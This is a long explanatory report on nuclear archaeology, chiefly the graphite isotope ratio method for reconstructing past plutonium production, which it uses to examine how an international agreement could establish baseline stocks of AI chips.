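# Nuclear archaeology and the late reconstruction of AI compute stocks

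## What is nuclear archaeology, and why compare it with counting AI chips?

Nuclear archaeology is the estimation of how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium a state has produced, using physical remains at its production sites and surviving operating records. Both are fissile materials, meaning they can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, and they are the hardest and most expensive part of a weapon to make. A state that gives up its weapons, or agrees to limit them, therefore has to account for its fissile material, often decades after its first reactor started up. If governments one day agree to limit the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, somebody will similarly have to work out how many each country already has.

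### How states make fissile material

Reactors make plutonium when uranium-238, the common isotope of uranium, absorbs a neutron and becomes uranium-239, which decays over some days into plutonium-239. The neutrons come from the fission of uranium-235, the rare isotope. Each fission releases about 2.4 neutrons. On average, one causes another fission, 0.4 are lost, and one turns an atom of uranium-238 into plutonium. Because each fission yields about one plutonium atom, plutonium output follows energy output, at about one gram for each megawatt-day of heat, according to *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter 1993), the paper that gave the field its name. A reactor running at 20 megawatts for 300 days would make roughly 6 kilograms. A moderately sophisticated weapon needs as little as 3 to 4 kilograms, according to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*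 (Göttsche 2024). To extract the plutonium, the operator dissolves the spent fuel and separates it chemically, a step called reprocessing, which leaves radioactive waste.

Producing highly enriched uranium does not require a reactor. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235 by weight, compared with 2 to 4 percent in fuel for commercial power reactors and typically 93 percent in weapons-grade uranium. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a product richer in uranium-235 and a depleted remainder, called tails. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and the amount of tails alone is not enough to determine which it made. In Fetter's example, 1,000 kilograms of tails could be left over from making either 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of reactor fuel.

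### Why disarmament needs a baseline

In arms control, a baseline is the agreed starting inventory against which inspectors check later compliance. Without one, an inspector who finds 100 kilograms in a store cannot tell whether the state began with 100 or 130.

As arsenals shrink, hidden fissile material matters more, because a secret reserve worth a dozen bombs is far more significant when a state has twenty declared warheads than when it has thousands. Counting warheads would not be enough, because most fissile material is not in warheads. Göttsche cites an assessment that the world held about 1,200 metric tons of highly enriched uranium in 2019, with only about 15 percent of it in weapons. A state that understated its material outside weapons could disarm publicly and rebuild its arsenal later.

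Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. The agency checks whether the declaration is correct (what the state declared is accurate) and complete (the state declared everything it has). In 1992, for example, North Korea declared that it had reprocessed damaged fuel rods once, in 1990, and had separated 84 grams of plutonium. Inspectors measured a plutonium-240 content of 2.4 percent in the plutonium they were shown, but about 2.25 percent in the plutonium left in the reprocessing waste. Plutonium-240 builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so the two figures should have matched if the plutonium and waste came from a single batch. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms more plutonium than it had declared, which would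 make the declaration incomplete even if it was correct about the 84 grams.

Inspectors can test correctness by weighing and measuring what a state shows them, but to test completeness they need evidence about what it has not shown them. Nuclear archaeology can provide such evidence.

### Fetter's problem and his answer

Steve Fetter, of the University of Maryland, wrote at a hopeful time. The United States and Russia had agreed to cut their combined arsenals from some 50,000 warheads to fewer than 10,000 by the end of the decade, and several countries that had come close to building a bomb had stopped, by choice or because outsiders stopped them. But North Korea's account of its reactor looked doubtful, some people doubted South Africa's declaration of the uranium it had enriched while pursuing a bomb, and it was unclear how anyone could check such claims.

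Fetter proposed checking records first. Inspectors would ask for a full production history, compare it with the original operating records, and compare those with records of uranium purchases, fuel fabrication and electricity use. He thought most declarations would pass. But people who knew a plant well could invent a consistent false history. They might claim that a reactor still held its first load of fuel, and hide the fuel they had removed. Or they might record bomb-grade uranium as a larger quantity of reactor fuel that would have required the same raw material and enrichment effort. Inspecting the plant's design would not expose either lie, since the same plant can run in many different ways.

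So he looked for physical evidence of how a plant had actually run, and proposed two kinds. The first is the long-lived radioactive isotopes that neutrons create in the permanent parts of a reactor core. Measuring these gives the fluence, which is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each unit of area, and the fluence gives the plutonium output. The graphite method uses the same principle. The second is the ratio of uranium-235 to the even rarer uranium-234 in enrichment tails, which differs according to whether the plant was making reactor fuel or bomb material.

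Fetter hoped that the reactor technique would come within about 10 percent of the true figure. He thought the laboratory measurements could be more accurate than that, but that gaps in the operating record, the reactor design and the computer model would limit the result. He conceded that 10 percent might seem optimistic, but argued that inspectors would have the state's own design details and records. The figure is therefore a forecast, and it depends on the records that the technique is meant to check. He ended by asking for a full-scale demonstration on a real reactor.

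### Production is not stock

Both of Fetter's techniques measure production over a period of years, which is a flow, but a baseline requires the stock that exists on a given date. To calculate the expected stock, an accountant starts with total production, adds anything the state received from abroad, and subtracts whatever it used up in tests or fuel, lost to waste, or transferred to someone else. The inventory difference is the gap between this expected stock and the stock that can be physically found and measured.

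Estimates of how much plutonium has left a country's stock can be less reliable than estimates of how much it produced, as American records show. In 2009 the United States held 2.4 tons less plutonium than its records implied, enough in theory for hundreds of weapons, and Göttsche notes that it is unclear whether the missing material ever existed. One reason for doubt is that the government estimated in 1996 that its waste contained 3.4 tons of plutonium, but later assessments put the figure at 12.7 tons. About 3.7 tons of that was material the government already knew about but had not classed as waste. These discrepancies appeared in a government's audit of itself. A government that wanted to hide plutonium could declare its production truthfully and exaggerate its losses, and even a perfect measurement of reactor output would not reveal this.

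The same distinction applies to AI. A compute stock is the total AI computing capacity that a country or firm holds at a given date. Chips differ so much in speed that counting them measures this capacity poorly, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022. If a newer chip does two and a half times the work of an H100, a thousand of them count as 2,500 H100-equivalents. The conversion depends on the kind of arithmetic compared, so two analysts can reach somewhat different totals for the same chips.

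Most of the data analysts have on AI chips measures flows. The research group Epoch AI, for instance, compiles chip sales, and GDELT Cloud's *AI chip sales*, the documentation of a service that republishes them, lists cumulative totals for each chip designer in H100-equivalents, units and megawatts of power draw. To turn these totals of past sales into a stock, analysts must subtract the chips that have failed or been scrapped, and to estimate one country's stock, they must also work out where the rest went. The subtraction is large because AI chips typically last only a few years, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so plutonium missed in 1960 is still a concern, while a chip missed ten years ago probably no longer matters.

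### Why AI agreements start with an inventory

The most detailed published proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs) and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Computation can't be observed from outside a building, so they propose tracking the chips, which are expensive and specialised. Frontier work needs thousands of them. A coalition of states would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor their use. It would forbid any concentration above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, which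 is about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices.

Other proposals begin similarly. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that a chip agreement start with a registry of advanced chips, with sellers and resellers reporting each transfer. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a registry in which owners record which chips they hold and where, and the entry is updated with each sale. A registry looks feasible because the supply chain is concentrated. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

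However, a registry covers only sales from the day it opens. Chips already in data centres, warehouses and resellers' stockrooms have to be added some other way. If their owners simply declare them, this raises a question the IAEA has long faced, which is whether the declarations are complete. Monitoring what chips do cannot answer that question, because it covers only the chips that the monitors know about.

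### Baker's comparison, and what came after

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is an early and still unusually thorough comparison of nuclear and AI verification. Baker reviewed how states had verified three kinds of nuclear agreement (nonproliferation treaties, American–Soviet and later American–Russian arms limits, and test bans) and asked whether rules on large-scale AI training would be harder to police.

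He was cautiously optimistic. The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failure. He expected fear of espionage, cost, and the lack of legal precedent to be obstacles for AI, but negotiators had overcome obstacles of similar size in the nuclear case. His optimism depended on somebody developing ways to inspect chips at an acceptable price without revealing their owners' secrets, and on states setting up a limited verification system early that they could strengthen quickly when the political will appeared.

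The track record supports Baker less firmly than it first seems to. As he points out, neither superpower is widely thought to have attempted the gravest breach of their treaties, a large hidden surplus of long-range weapons, so the verification systems were not tested against one. The public also would not know about a breach that a state had hidden well. The failures he lists are more instructive. Until the 1990s the IAEA's standard safeguards concentrated on facilities that states had declared, so inspectors were checking whether declarations were correct rather than whether they were complete. Iraq came close to a bomb with secret facilities, some of them in buildings next to the ones that inspectors were visiting.

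Baker also listed differences between nuclear and AI verification. Uranium centrifuges scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can collect on a cloth and identify, and he saw no obvious equivalent for AI. But far fewer companies are involved in supplying advanced chips than in supplying uranium, and his outline for verifying chip accounts uses that concentration. He would put instruments on chip-making machines and monitors at factory gates, and inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the matching chips. Most of the plan is meant to keep declared chips from going missing in future, with searches for secret data centres as a second layer. He argued that reliable accounts are possible under a treaty with the right obligations, but did not try to estimate how many chips a country had bought before it signed.

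Researchers have since done a good deal of work, most of it on what happens after the hardware is known. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, reviewed ten ways of detecting a breach. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) aims to let the operator of a computing cluster prove to an auditor that it ran no undeclared work there, which assumes that the auditor knows about the cluster. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on a similar problem, considers the objection that a government could build data centres the verifier has never heard of. It grants that tracking chips is a very important upstream problem, but leaves it out of scope as more a matter of politics than of technology.

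Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties, more data than Baker had used. They found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors in 47 percent of cases. They recommend a new inspectorate for AI, with continuous remote monitoring as its main tool. They also think civilian use makes AI harder to police than weapons were, and contrast a cluster of AI chips with sarin, which has no civilian use. The contrast is much weaker for uranium, which does have civilian uses, and Baker had counted civilian use among the similarities for that reason. The paper's proposed data sources include power grids and semiconductor exports, which could in principle also provide evidence about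 the past, but the system is designed to monitor current activity.

No published study appears to apply nuclear archaeology to AI chips. The closest proposal is Naci Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, which assumes that TSMC keeps a list of the identifiers it burns into its chips. Cankaya urges the company to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of that list now, so that any later alteration could be detected, because he expects the parties to dispute any claim about past production once the political stakes are high. This would preserve evidence in advance, whereas nuclear archaeologists mostly start work after the chance to do so has passed. Comparing nuclear archaeology with counting AI chips therefore means combining separate literatures. Physicists and historians of weapons programmes reconstruct past production from reactors, waste and old ledgers,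 while researchers on AI verification have borrowed inspectors, seals and registries from arms control but not these methods.

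## How does reactor graphite show how much plutonium was made?

The Graphite Isotope Ratio Method (GIRM) is the most developed technique in nuclear archaeology. It applies Fetter's idea of working out a reactor's fluence from its permanent parts. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Washington State, developed it from 1993 with Department of Energy funding, and its staff wrote much of the technical literature. The method suits a late count because neutrons alter the graphite around the fuel whether or not anyone kept records.

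### Why graphite, and why ratios

Many plutonium-producing reactors have a core of stacked graphite blocks, which slow neutrons, making them more likely to split uranium-235. Fuel rods sit in channels through the blocks. A full core can have up to 2,000 channels, each about six metres long, and hold 50 to 200 tonnes of uranium, according to Gesh's *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (2004).

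Operators replace the fuel often, so it gives no lifetime record. They also replace control rods and coolant pipes, which would show only what the reactor had made since the last replacement. Reid, Morgan and colleagues (1999) explain in *Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report* that PNNL also rejected the shielding around the core, because the number of neutrons reaching it varies too much from place to place. The graphite remained, and Reid and colleagues knew of no large production reactor in the United States, Britain, France or Russia whose operators had replaced a significant part of it.

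Even very pure graphite contains traces of elements such as boron, titanium and uranium, at a few parts per million or less. Neutrons change these impurities at predictable rates. The carbon itself is not a useful indicator, because nitrogen in the core also turns into carbon when it absorbs neutrons, and some reactors use carbon dioxide as a coolant.

The starting ratio between two isotopes of an impurity element is known, but the starting amount of the impurity is not, so measuring how much of it has disappeared would not work. Boron varied from 0.04 to 3 parts per million across six grades of graphite from Hanford, the site of the first American production reactors. Manufacturing does not change the natural isotope ratio, except in very light elements such as lithium. Natural boron is 19.9 percent boron-10 and 80.1 percent boron-11, a ratio of 0.248, however much boron a block contains.

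### From a changed ratio to a fluence

Boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and then splits into lithium and helium, while boron-11 hardly absorbs them. As neutrons pass through the graphite, the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 therefore falls.

Physicists express how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons as a cross-section, written σ, which is its effective size as a target. The unit is the barn, or 10^-24 square centimetres. Each small addition to the fluence, Φ, removes the same fraction of the atoms that remain, so an isotope that starts with N0 atoms ends with N0 × exp(−σΦ). Dividing this expression for isotope a by the same expression for isotope b gives the equation at the centre of the method:

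R = R0 × exp(−(σa − σb)Φ)

Here R is the measured ratio of a to b and R0 is the natural ratio. The unknown starting quantity has cancelled out. Rearranging gives the fluence:

Φ = ln(R0/R) / (σa − σb)

This simple form holds as long as neutrons only remove the two isotopes and do not create them. It does not hold for titanium, because titanium-48 becomes titanium-49 when it absorbs a neutron. *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method* (Jung and Göttsche, 2022) uses the general version, N(t) = exp(At) × N(0), which a computer solves. N lists the amount of every isotope in the chain, and the matrix A holds the rates at which each turns into the others.

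*Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) lists requirements for the two isotopes whose ratio is measured. Both must belong to the same element and be stable or very long-lived, since otherwise the ratio would also change with time. At least one must absorb neutrons at a useful rate. No other element should turn into either of them in significant amounts. The element cannot be a noble gas, because noble gases leak, and the graphite must contain some of it.

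### Which element suits which reactor

The same equation shows how an error in the laboratory feeds into the result. A small relative error in the ratio produces a relative error in the fluence of

ΔΦ/Φ = (ΔR/R) / ((σa − σb)Φ)

When the ratio has barely changed, the denominator is small, so a tiny measurement error causes a large error in the fluence. When the ratio has fallen to a tenth of its natural value, the denominator is 2.3, and a 1 percent error in the ratio causes an error of only 0.43 percent in the fluence. Precision keeps improving until too few atoms are left to measure. In reactors as powerful as those at Hanford, boron-10 drops below measurable levels within a few years. Analysts therefore need a rough idea of a reactor's power and years of operation before choosing an element. Gesh sorts the main elements as follows.

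| Element | Ratios | Fluence range |
|---|---|---|
| Boron | boron-10 to boron-11 | Low |
| Lithium | lithium-6 to lithium-7 | Low to intermediate |
| Titanium | titanium-48 to titanium-49 | Intermediate to high |
| Uranium | uranium-235 to uranium-238; uranium-236 to uranium-238 | Low to high |
| Plutonium, formed from the uranium impurity | plutonium-240, -241 and -242, each to plutonium-239 | Low to high |

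An indicator can also fail by reaching equilibrium. The ratio of samarium-148 to samarium-149 rises steeply with fluence at first, then levels off once neutrons are destroying samarium-149 as fast as they create it.

Uranium is a useful impurity to measure because it yields several isotope ratios, which analysts can check against one another. Someone trying to fool inspectors by adding foreign material to the core would have to get all of them right. Reid and colleagues tested the method on ten small graphite samples irradiated in a research reactor at the University of Missouri. They then separated the uranium and plutonium and measured six ratios, with uncertainties below 3 percent. The results agreed well with a computer model, though somewhat less well for the two heaviest plutonium isotopes.

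The test also showed how easily samples become contaminated. Two of the three kinds of graphite chosen for the test contained stray uranium from handling near the storage area. Two of the ten irradiated samples were unusable, and machining the surfaces had not cleaned them. The graphite held only about 2 to 12 parts per billion of uranium, so even slight contamination could spoil a sample. Contamination is likely to be worse in a real production reactor, because failed fuel elements leave uranium and plutonium on the channel walls.

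### From one sample to the whole core

An inspector lowers a drilling machine into a fuel channel and cuts out a cylinder of graphite about one centimetre wide and two centimetres long. Engineers have long used such machines to study how graphite ages. The machines can reach almost any part of the core and locate each sample precisely, which the later steps depend on. The laboratory cleans the sample and analyses it with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. Measuring boron requires only a small patch of the sample's surface, but measuring titanium, uranium or plutonium destroys the sample.

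Next, analysts build a computer model of one fuel channel and the graphite around it to calculate how the graphite's isotope ratio changes as plutonium builds up in the fuel. This gives a curve from which they can read grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel. In Gesh's example, a sample from BEPO, an early British research reactor, indicated about 0.16 grams per centimetre over the reactor's life. The corresponding fluence, about 10^21 neutrons per square centimetre, agreed well with the published peak value for that core.

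A graphite sample shows the neutron fluence only near the spot where it was taken. Neutrons escape through the outside of the core, so the fluence peaks in the middle and is roughly a quarter as high at the edge. Boron isotope ratios therefore vary widely within the core. Kang's *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration* (2011) gives simulated ratios for one channel of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor: 0.051 at the bottom, 0.0033 near the middle and 0.049 at the top.

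Analysts cannot average such ratios directly. Suppose half the graphite received twice the average fluence, enough to cut its ratio to a hundredth of the natural value, and the other half received none. The average ratio would be about half the natural value, which corresponds to less than a third of the true average fluence. Analysts therefore convert each sample's ratio into local plutonium production, then fit a smooth three-dimensional function to these values, giving more weight to the more certain samples. The function is usually built from cosines because the neutron flux has roughly that shape. Multiplying the fitted average, in grams per centimetre, by the total length of fuel gives the reactor's lifetime plutonium production.

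### A worked example

Take a core with 50 tonnes of natural uranium, the size of Yongbyon's, and suppose the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 has fallen to a tenth of its natural value, from 0.248 to 0.0248. The cross-section of boron-11 is small enough to ignore, which leaves

Φ = ln(10) / σ = 2.303 / σ

The value of σ needs some care. Standard tables give boron-10 about 3,840 barns for neutrons moving at room-temperature speed, and with that value the fluence comes to 6 × 10^20 neutrons per square centimetre. But a reactor also contains many faster neutrons, which boron-10 absorbs much less readily, and the Yongbyon simulations count those too. The average cross-section is then lower. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt calculate one atom of boron-10 to every 44.9 of boron-11 at a fluence of 1.95 × 10^21, which implies about 1,240 barns. Jung and Göttsche, with a different code, match a ratio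 of 0.04 to a fluence of 1.46 × 10^21, which implies about 1,250. Using 1,240 barns, or 1.24 × 10^-21 square centimetres:

Φ = 2.303 / (1.24 × 10^-21) ≈ 1.86 × 10^21 neutrons per square centimetre

To get to plutonium, the simplest step is to scale. In de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's simulation the reactor has made 77 kilograms when the fluence reaches 1.95 × 10^21, or 39.5 kilograms for each 10^21. So

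1.86 × 39.5 ≈ 73 kilograms

Jung and Göttsche's fitted formula, m = 31.96 × ln(r) − 44.97, also gives about 73 kilograms. Here m is kilograms of plutonium and r is the inverted ratio, boron-11 to boron-10, which is 40.3 in this case. Their narrower range of 57 to 62 kilograms becomes 73 to 79 when scaled up from their lower fluence. Energy output offers a cruder check. At about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, 73 kilograms requires 73,000 megawatt-days, or ten years at a steady 20 megawatts, which is a plausible operating life for a small reactor.

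Either cross-section would have worked, provided the same kind of neutron count was used throughout. Mixing the two kinds, by multiplying the 6 × 10^20 from the standard tables by 39.5, would give 24 kilograms, a third of the right answer. Reid and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in Missouri, where fluences measured with metal wires beside the samples averaged 1.7 times those the reactor operator had reported. They attributed the gap to the operator's approximate figures and to different definitions of slow neutrons.

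For simplicity, the example assumes that one ratio is typical of the whole core, that the mixture of fast and slow neutrons never changed, that the boron started at exactly the natural ratio, and that only neutrons altered it. It also treats plutonium as strictly proportional to fluence, which is roughly true only if the operator takes the fuel out early. Plutonium-239 itself fissions and absorbs neutrons, so fuel that stays in longer yields less plutonium for the same fluence. The 73 kilograms is the total amount produced, which is not the same as the stock.

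### The Trawsfynydd test

The main evidence that the method works on a real reactor comes from Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales. It had Magnox reactors, a British design with natural-uranium fuel, a graphite core and carbon dioxide cooling. PNNL had already tried the technique on graphite from a Hanford reactor and from France's G-2. Britain then offered samples from the Trawsfynydd core while decommissioning the station. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) dates the test to 1995–96.

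The British gave PNNL the core and fuel designs and data on the fuel cycle, but withheld the figure for total plutonium until PNNL had finished its estimate. PNNL received 90 small samples from known positions next to the fuel. Because the reactor had run at fairly high power for years, boron would have been useless, so the team measured the ratio between titanium-48 and titanium-49 instead. It converted each ratio into grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel, fitted a map to the 90 values and multiplied by the length of fuel. The total agreed, within the stated uncertainty, with the operator's figure, which came from records of reprocessing that reactor's fuel.

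The test was blind and covered a full-sized reactor, which makes it much stronger evidence than any simulation. It was also an easy case in some respects, because the operator cooperated and had good design information to share, and nobody doubted its honesty. The accounts by Gesh and by Reid and colleagues in 1999 give neither the tonnage nor the width of the uncertainty, so "within uncertainty" could mean a close match or a loose one. PNNL did not publish the estimate itself until 2009, in Reid, Gerlach and colleagues' *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate*.

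### How accurate is it?

Wood and colleagues claim standard errors below 2 percent for "well-characterized graphite reactors". They add that an estimate covering several reactors would be even more accurate, because independent errors partly cancel. Others have been more cautious, beginning with Fetter, who hoped for 10 percent. Gasner and Glaser (2011), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, cite earlier work that put the uncertainty of the graphite method at ±3 to 7 percent.

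The 2 percent figure is probably related to an analysis by Patrick Heasler and colleagues, which found an uncertainty of 1.6 percent for a generic graphite reactor. The largest contributions came from the radius of the fuel rods, the temperature of the fuel and the density of the graphite. Errors from measurement or contamination were typically about ten times smaller. A laboratory can therefore measure the ratio in a reactor's graphite far more precisely than anyone can estimate that reactor's plutonium production from it.

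Jung and Göttsche modelled one fuel channel of the Yongbyon reactor and one of a CANDU, a Canadian type of heavy-water reactor. They chose plausible ranges for the quantities an inspector might not know, including the thermal power and the fuel's burnup, which is the energy the fuel has released per unit of mass by the time the operator removes it. They drew many combinations of values from those ranges, calculated the plutonium for each, and reported the interval that contained 95 percent of the results.

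For Yongbyon, assuming a measured boron ratio of 0.04, the precision of the plutonium estimate depended heavily on how well inspectors knew the burnup. If they knew it was between 0.3 and 0.5 megawatt-days per kilogram, the estimate was uncertain by 3.4 percent either side of the midpoint. If they knew only that it was between 0.2 and 1.3, the uncertainty rose to 8.4 percent. The corresponding figures for the CANDU reactor were 7 and 10 percent. Uncertainty about thermal power made almost no difference, even when its range was wide. The estimate also depended on nuclear data, particularly the rates at which uranium-238, titanium-48 and boron-10 absorb neutrons.

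The better Yongbyon figure is fairly consistent with Wood and colleagues' claim, since a 95 percent interval of ±3.4 percent corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7 percent. But Jung and Göttsche left out several of the uncertainties that Heasler's team had found most important, such as the radius of the fuel rods, and did not model the variation across the core. A complete analysis would probably give wider intervals. Jung and Göttsche's finding on nuclear data also weakens the argument that errors cancel across several reactors, because using the same slightly wrong value for uranium-238 each time would bias every estimate in the same direction. A false fuel history repeated at each reactor would have the same effect.

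Sources differ on how much operating history the method needs. Gesh writes that it does not require detailed knowledge of the history, although such knowledge reduces the uncertainty, and Kang writes that samples would allow an accurate estimate without it. Jung and Göttsche call specific information about the history crucial. They disagree less than it seems, because graphite alone narrows production to a fairly limited range, but reducing the error from around 10 percent to 2 to 4 percent depends largely on information that the state supplies. A comparison between a late chip count and the nuclear case should therefore not treat 2 percent as the error achievable from physical evidence without records.

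### North Korea's reactor

North Korea's 5 MWe reactor at Yongbyon, named for its designed electrical output of five megawatts, is the obvious place to use GIRM. It has a graphite core similar to that of Britain's Calder Hall reactors, has operated on and off since 1986, and is the source of the country's plutonium. No inspector has taken graphite out of it for this purpose, so researchers have had to rely on simulations.

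Kang wanted to show how inspectors might test North Korea's 2008 plutonium declaration. An expert at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute simulated boron ratios at 200 positions in a quarter of the core, which represents the whole because the core is symmetrical. Kang used a simpler model of a single fuel rod to convert the ratios into local plutonium estimates and fitted a function to these, which gave a total of 42.84 kilograms. The detailed simulation that generated the ratios gave 42.39 kilograms, a difference of 1.1 percent.

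That agreement shows only that the conversion and the fitting lose little information when there are 200 clean samples. Both totals were calculated by computer, and the test involved no contamination, drilling or doubt about the fuel. The 42 kilograms is also not an estimate of what North Korea made, because Kang assumed that a single load of fuel stayed in the core throughout, whereas the operators had unloaded the core in 1994 and 2005. For the same years of operation, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's simulations total about 52 kilograms, nearly a quarter more. This gap comes from the choice of model and assumptions, and it is far larger than the 1.1 percent difference in the test.

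De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt used ONIX, an open-source program that North Korean scientists can also run, and public information about when the reactor had operated and at what power. They estimated that it produced 77 kilograms of plutonium up to 2020, give or take 9.9. They then assumed losses of 10 percent in reprocessing and another 10 percent in making metal, and subtracted 22 kilograms for nuclear tests, which left a stock of 40.4 kilograms, give or take 8.

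These totals come from the public operating record, not from graphite measurements. GIRM could reduce the 13 percent margin of error on production. A search using ONIX found that boron would be the best impurity to measure for this purpose. A 2 percent error in measuring its isotope ratio would shift the total by less than a kilogram. Dysprosium was nearly as good. With samarium, the same error would shift the total by 11 kilograms, so it is worth using only if the laboratory can measure it very precisely. These figures cover only measurement error, which is the smallest source of error if Heasler's team is right.

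Graphite measurements might settle a long-running question about how much plutonium North Korea made at Yongbyon. The reactor stopped for some 70 to 100 days in 1989, and outside analysts have suspected that North Korea removed part or all of the fuel then and separated the plutonium. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt also ran a scenario with a full discharge in 1989, which raises their estimate of the stock to 45.7 kilograms and implies total production of about 84 kilograms, some 7 more than in their main scenario. The margins of error overlap, so the public record cannot show which scenario is right. Graphite measurements probably could with an error of 3.4 percent, or under 3 kilograms, but it would be difficult with an error of 8.4 percent, or about 6.5 kilograms. The smaller error requires a well-established fuel history, and Yongbyon's is disputed.

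The same study simulated monitor tags, an idea from earlier work, for a reactor that keeps running under an agreement. Inspectors would place small pieces of metal containing chosen isotopes in the core and collect them every year or so. In the simulations, the error in the plutonium estimate was at most 0.7 percent, again counting only measurement error. Nobody has yet produced a definite design, and tags would give no information about the years before inspectors installed them.

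### Where the method runs out

Inspectors have to enter the reactor, drill its core and take the samples away, and a state can refuse any of these steps. North Korea has, with few exceptions, kept international inspectors from monitoring its plutonium facilities. A state could also rebuild the core with fresh graphite, and then the isotope ratios would show only what the reactor had made since. If inspectors suspected this, some indicators could help them date recent irradiation, but not estimate how much plutonium the reactor had made before the rebuild.

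The best indicator isotopes are stable, so their altered ratios last as long as the graphite does. Demolition is a bigger threat to the evidence than time. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt say that inspectors need access before full dismantlement. A block in a waste store may still have an altered ratio, but it contributes little to a fluence map without a reliable record of where it sat in the core. Some countries plan to wait decades before dismantling. NDA's *Waste Stream 9G311 Graphite ILW* (2019), an inventory sheet from Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, assumes that work to dismantle Trawsfynydd's graphite will begin in 2074.

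Some reactors used part of their neutron output to make tritium, the heavy form of hydrogen that boosts many weapons. The graphite would show the total fluence, and inspectors would need to know how to divide it between tritium and plutonium production. Jung and Göttsche note that other studies suggest a variant of the method could distinguish the two to some extent.

Many production reactors also have no graphite. Wood and colleagues count more than 25 graphite plants in seven countries, which made over 250 tonnes of plutonium, and more than 18 heavy-water plants in ten countries, which made over 100 tonnes. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons as graphite does. It has played a larger part in more recent weapons programmes, such as those of Israel, India and Pakistan, so the original method does not cover many of the states that future talks might involve.

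Gasner and Glaser proposed sampling the calandria instead. This vessel, which heavy-water reactors typically have, holds the heavy water, and the fuel channels pass through it. It is close to the fuel and offers many places to take a sample. In research and production reactors it is usually made of an aluminium alloy. An old piece of nuclear-grade aluminium that Gasner and Glaser analysed contained 2 parts per million of boron and 200 of titanium, along with iron, copper and other elements. Fluences are much higher than in graphite reactors, so boron-10 burns away quickly. Chlorine, calcium, titanium and nickel then become the useful indicators, though nuclear data for some of their isotopes are poor.

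They also changed the sampling. An inspector would take samples along a single fuel channel and work out its average fluence, rather than fit one map to samples from the whole core. A computer model of the full core then relates that channel's fluence to the fluence in every other channel, which gives an estimate of the reactor's total plutonium production. Each further channel provides another estimate of the same total. Gasner and Glaser modelled Canada's NRX reactor, because India's CIRUS was a copy of it and Pakistan's first Khushab reactor is reportedly similar. In their example, an average fluence of 4 × 10^22 in one ring of channels corresponds to 264 kilograms of plutonium. This approach needs fewer samples but depends more on the model, and an error in the modelled neutron distribution would affect every channel's estimate.

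When they wrote, nobody had tested the idea in a heavy-water reactor, and they called for a full-scale exercise. Wood and colleagues list a proof-of-principle application in 2012. PNNL had earlier done similar demonstrations on metal parts from two research reactors, one in Michigan and one in Tbilisi, Georgia. None of these matches Trawsfynydd, where the team made its estimate for a full-scale power reactor without knowing the answer.

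Nobody appears to have used the method to check a real declaration. Wood and colleagues' chronology, which runs from Fetter's idea to 2012, lists only simulations, laboratory development, equipment, training of sampling teams and demonstrations. In 2021 de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt described its use at Yongbyon as something for a future agreement. The closest case is Trawsfynydd, whose owner volunteered the samples and had no declaration in dispute.

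## What do enrichment plants and reprocessing waste still reveal?

Reactor graphite gives no information about highly enriched uranium, and states hold far more of that for weapons than they hold plutonium. The latest count by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, is *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). It gives a world total of about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium is in weapons or available for them, compared with 140 tonnes of the plutonium.

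Outsiders know the uranium total only roughly. Relying on a 2015 IPFM report, *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (Connick, Hirst and colleagues, 2021) puts the uncertainty in past production at plus or minus 120 tonnes, enough for about 5,000 weapons. IPFM's newest totals have no margin of error. According to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*, only the American and British weapon figures are based on official data, and the rest are outside estimates, "often with large uncertainties".

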